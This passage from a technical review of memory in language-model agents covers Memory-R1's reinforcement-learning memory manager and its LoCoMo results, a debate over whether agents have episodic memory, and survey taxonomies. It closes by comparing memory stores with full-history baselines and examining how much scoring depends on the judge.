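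A second model receives the 60 entries most similar to a question, selects the relevant ones and answers. Both models earn a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The answering model stays fixed while the manager trains, so the manager earns reward only if the store it leaves leads to the right answer.

Training used 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and testing used 1,307 others. The table gives two scores for each of two underlying models. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and the judge score reflects whether another language model considers the answer right. Mem0 uses the same four operations without training.

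| System | F1, Llama 8B | Judge, Llama 8B | F1, Qwen 7B | Judge, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Memory-R1's design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1, best RL version | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

The version that imitated GPT-5, without RL, achieved most of the improvement over Mem0. With Llama, a second RL algorithm did slightly worse than imitation on both scores. RL still has a practical advantage because it needs only questions with known answers, not a stronger model to copy.

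F1 also favors short answers. When Yan and colleagues trained the answering model on the judge's score instead of exact matches, its F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7 while its judge score rose from 57.5 to 63.6. Asked whether two people had studied together, the model trained on exact matches replied "Yes", while the one trained on the judge's score gave a full sentence with an explanation. Some of Memory-R1's lead in F1 over untrained systems may therefore come from shorter answers rather than better memory.

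Researchers have continued to develop agents that learn to manage their own memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a progression from hand-written rules, through systems that use RL for some memory operations, to systems that learn the whole process. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* covers AtomMem, a 2026 system that learns when to create, read, update and delete entries. It also warns that learned control makes agents more complex and harder to maintain. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) also treats memory management as something an agent should learn.

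### Do these agents have episodic memory?

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents still lack true episodic memory. They say episodic memory must have five properties, and the table shows which of these they think each of three existing approaches has. The external store is the ordinary kind, which holds chunks of text and retrieves them by similarity.

| Property | Context window | External store | Fine-tuned weights |
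|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts however much new input arrives | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can reason about the content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from a single exposure | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Keeps the details of one particular event | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Records when, where and why it happened | Yes | No | No |

Since no approach has all five, Pink and colleagues propose combining them. The agent would divide its experience into episodes, save them with their context, and bring relevant ones back into the window. It would also periodically train its weights on the stored episodes, much as people are thought to build general knowledge from particular events.

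They consider two objections, that longer context windows will be enough and that richer external stores will be. They reply to the first that a designer would have to know in advance how far back an agent might need to look, and that very long windows either use a lot of resources or are compressed in ways that lose detail. They reply to the second that a store that only grows uses more and more resources and eventually needs a way to forget.

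These replies support consolidation into the weights as a way to save space and build general skills. But consolidation isn't among the five properties, so an agent could have episodic memory by this definition without changing its weights. MemRL comes fairly close to this. It saves a summary after a single run, keeps it indefinitely, and gives it to the model as text. It mostly lacks context, because its records have no separate field for when or where the events happened.

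Pink and colleagues also attribute every property except long-term storage to human working memory. They therefore distinguish the two memories only by how long they store information, and leave out the ability to replace old information quickly. This omission is serious for a designer because MemAgent and MEM1 depend on that ability.

Surveys of the field draw the lines in other places.

| Survey | How it divides agent memory |
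|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | By content (procedural experience or conceptual knowledge) and by whether it lasts beyond one run |
| *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* | By form, function and change over time |
| *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* | By location (inside or outside the model), by human memory type, and by whether it serves the user or the agent |
| *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* | By structure: lightweight semantic, entity-centric, episodic and reflective, or structured and hierarchical |

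Under the last scheme, MemAgent is lightweight semantic memory and MEM1 is structured and hierarchical memory, although both keep one short text and repeatedly rewrite it. Liang and colleagues ask whether a memory lasts beyond one run, a distinction that groups MemAgent with MEM1 and separates them from MemRL and Memory-R1.

A long-lasting store isn't necessarily episodic, however. When Memory-R1 merges Andrew's two adoptions into one entry about his dogs, the result is closer to what Tulving called semantic memory, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* accordingly classes it as entity-centric. MemRL's records are closer to episodic memory because each describes a single run.

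### Would the whole history do as well?

An external store is useful only if it works better than giving the model the full history. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* warns that many benchmarks can't test this because their histories fit within a modern context window. LoCoMo's conversations average about 20,000 tokens by its count, and MemBench's about 100,000, while several models can now read a million. Of the five benchmarks it examines, only the larger version of LongMemEval, with over a million tokens, clearly requires external memory. The paper bases these judgements on length and complexity rather than measured accuracy.

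The survey therefore proposes that researchers report a context saturation gap:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history

Both scores should come from the same model. Yan and colleagues compared Memory-R1 only with other memory systems, not with a model that read the whole conversation, so this number can't be calculated from their results.

Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison in their tests of MEM1. On tasks with two questions, a 7B model did almost equally well with the A-MEM store and with its full history. With 16 questions, A-MEM raised the average number of correct answers from 0.17 to 0.73, though the agent took about six times as long. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-4o scored 25.5 with its full history, 24.5 with A-MEM and 13.8 when the program deleted older text. A-MEM thus did nearly as well as the full history there while using about a third as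 much of the context window.

Along with MemAgent's results, this suggests that a store or a running summary improves accuracy mainly when the history is too long for the model to handle well. That length depends on the model, and newer models may handle much longer histories than the ones in these tests, which were mostly small and all from 2025 or earlier.

The scoring method can affect a system's benchmark score as much as its memory design does. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* compared six systems on LoCoMo using three different sets of instructions for the judge. Nemori's score ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 depending on the instructions, a wider range than the gap between many competing designs. The rankings were steadier, and F1 produced a similar order, with only neighbouring systems changing places. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a small open model had a larger effect, lowering Nemori's score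 from 0.78 to 0.45 and raising the share of its memory operations with formatting errors from 18 to 30 per cent.

Using a store can also save time and tokens, but it doesn't always. Answering from the full LoCoMo history took 1.7 seconds on average. Five of the six memory systems were faster, at 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, but the sixth, MemoryOS, took 32 seconds. Building the stores took between 36 minutes and 15 hours. Nemori used about 7 million tokens to build its store, equivalent to including a whole 20,000-token conversation in 350 prompts.
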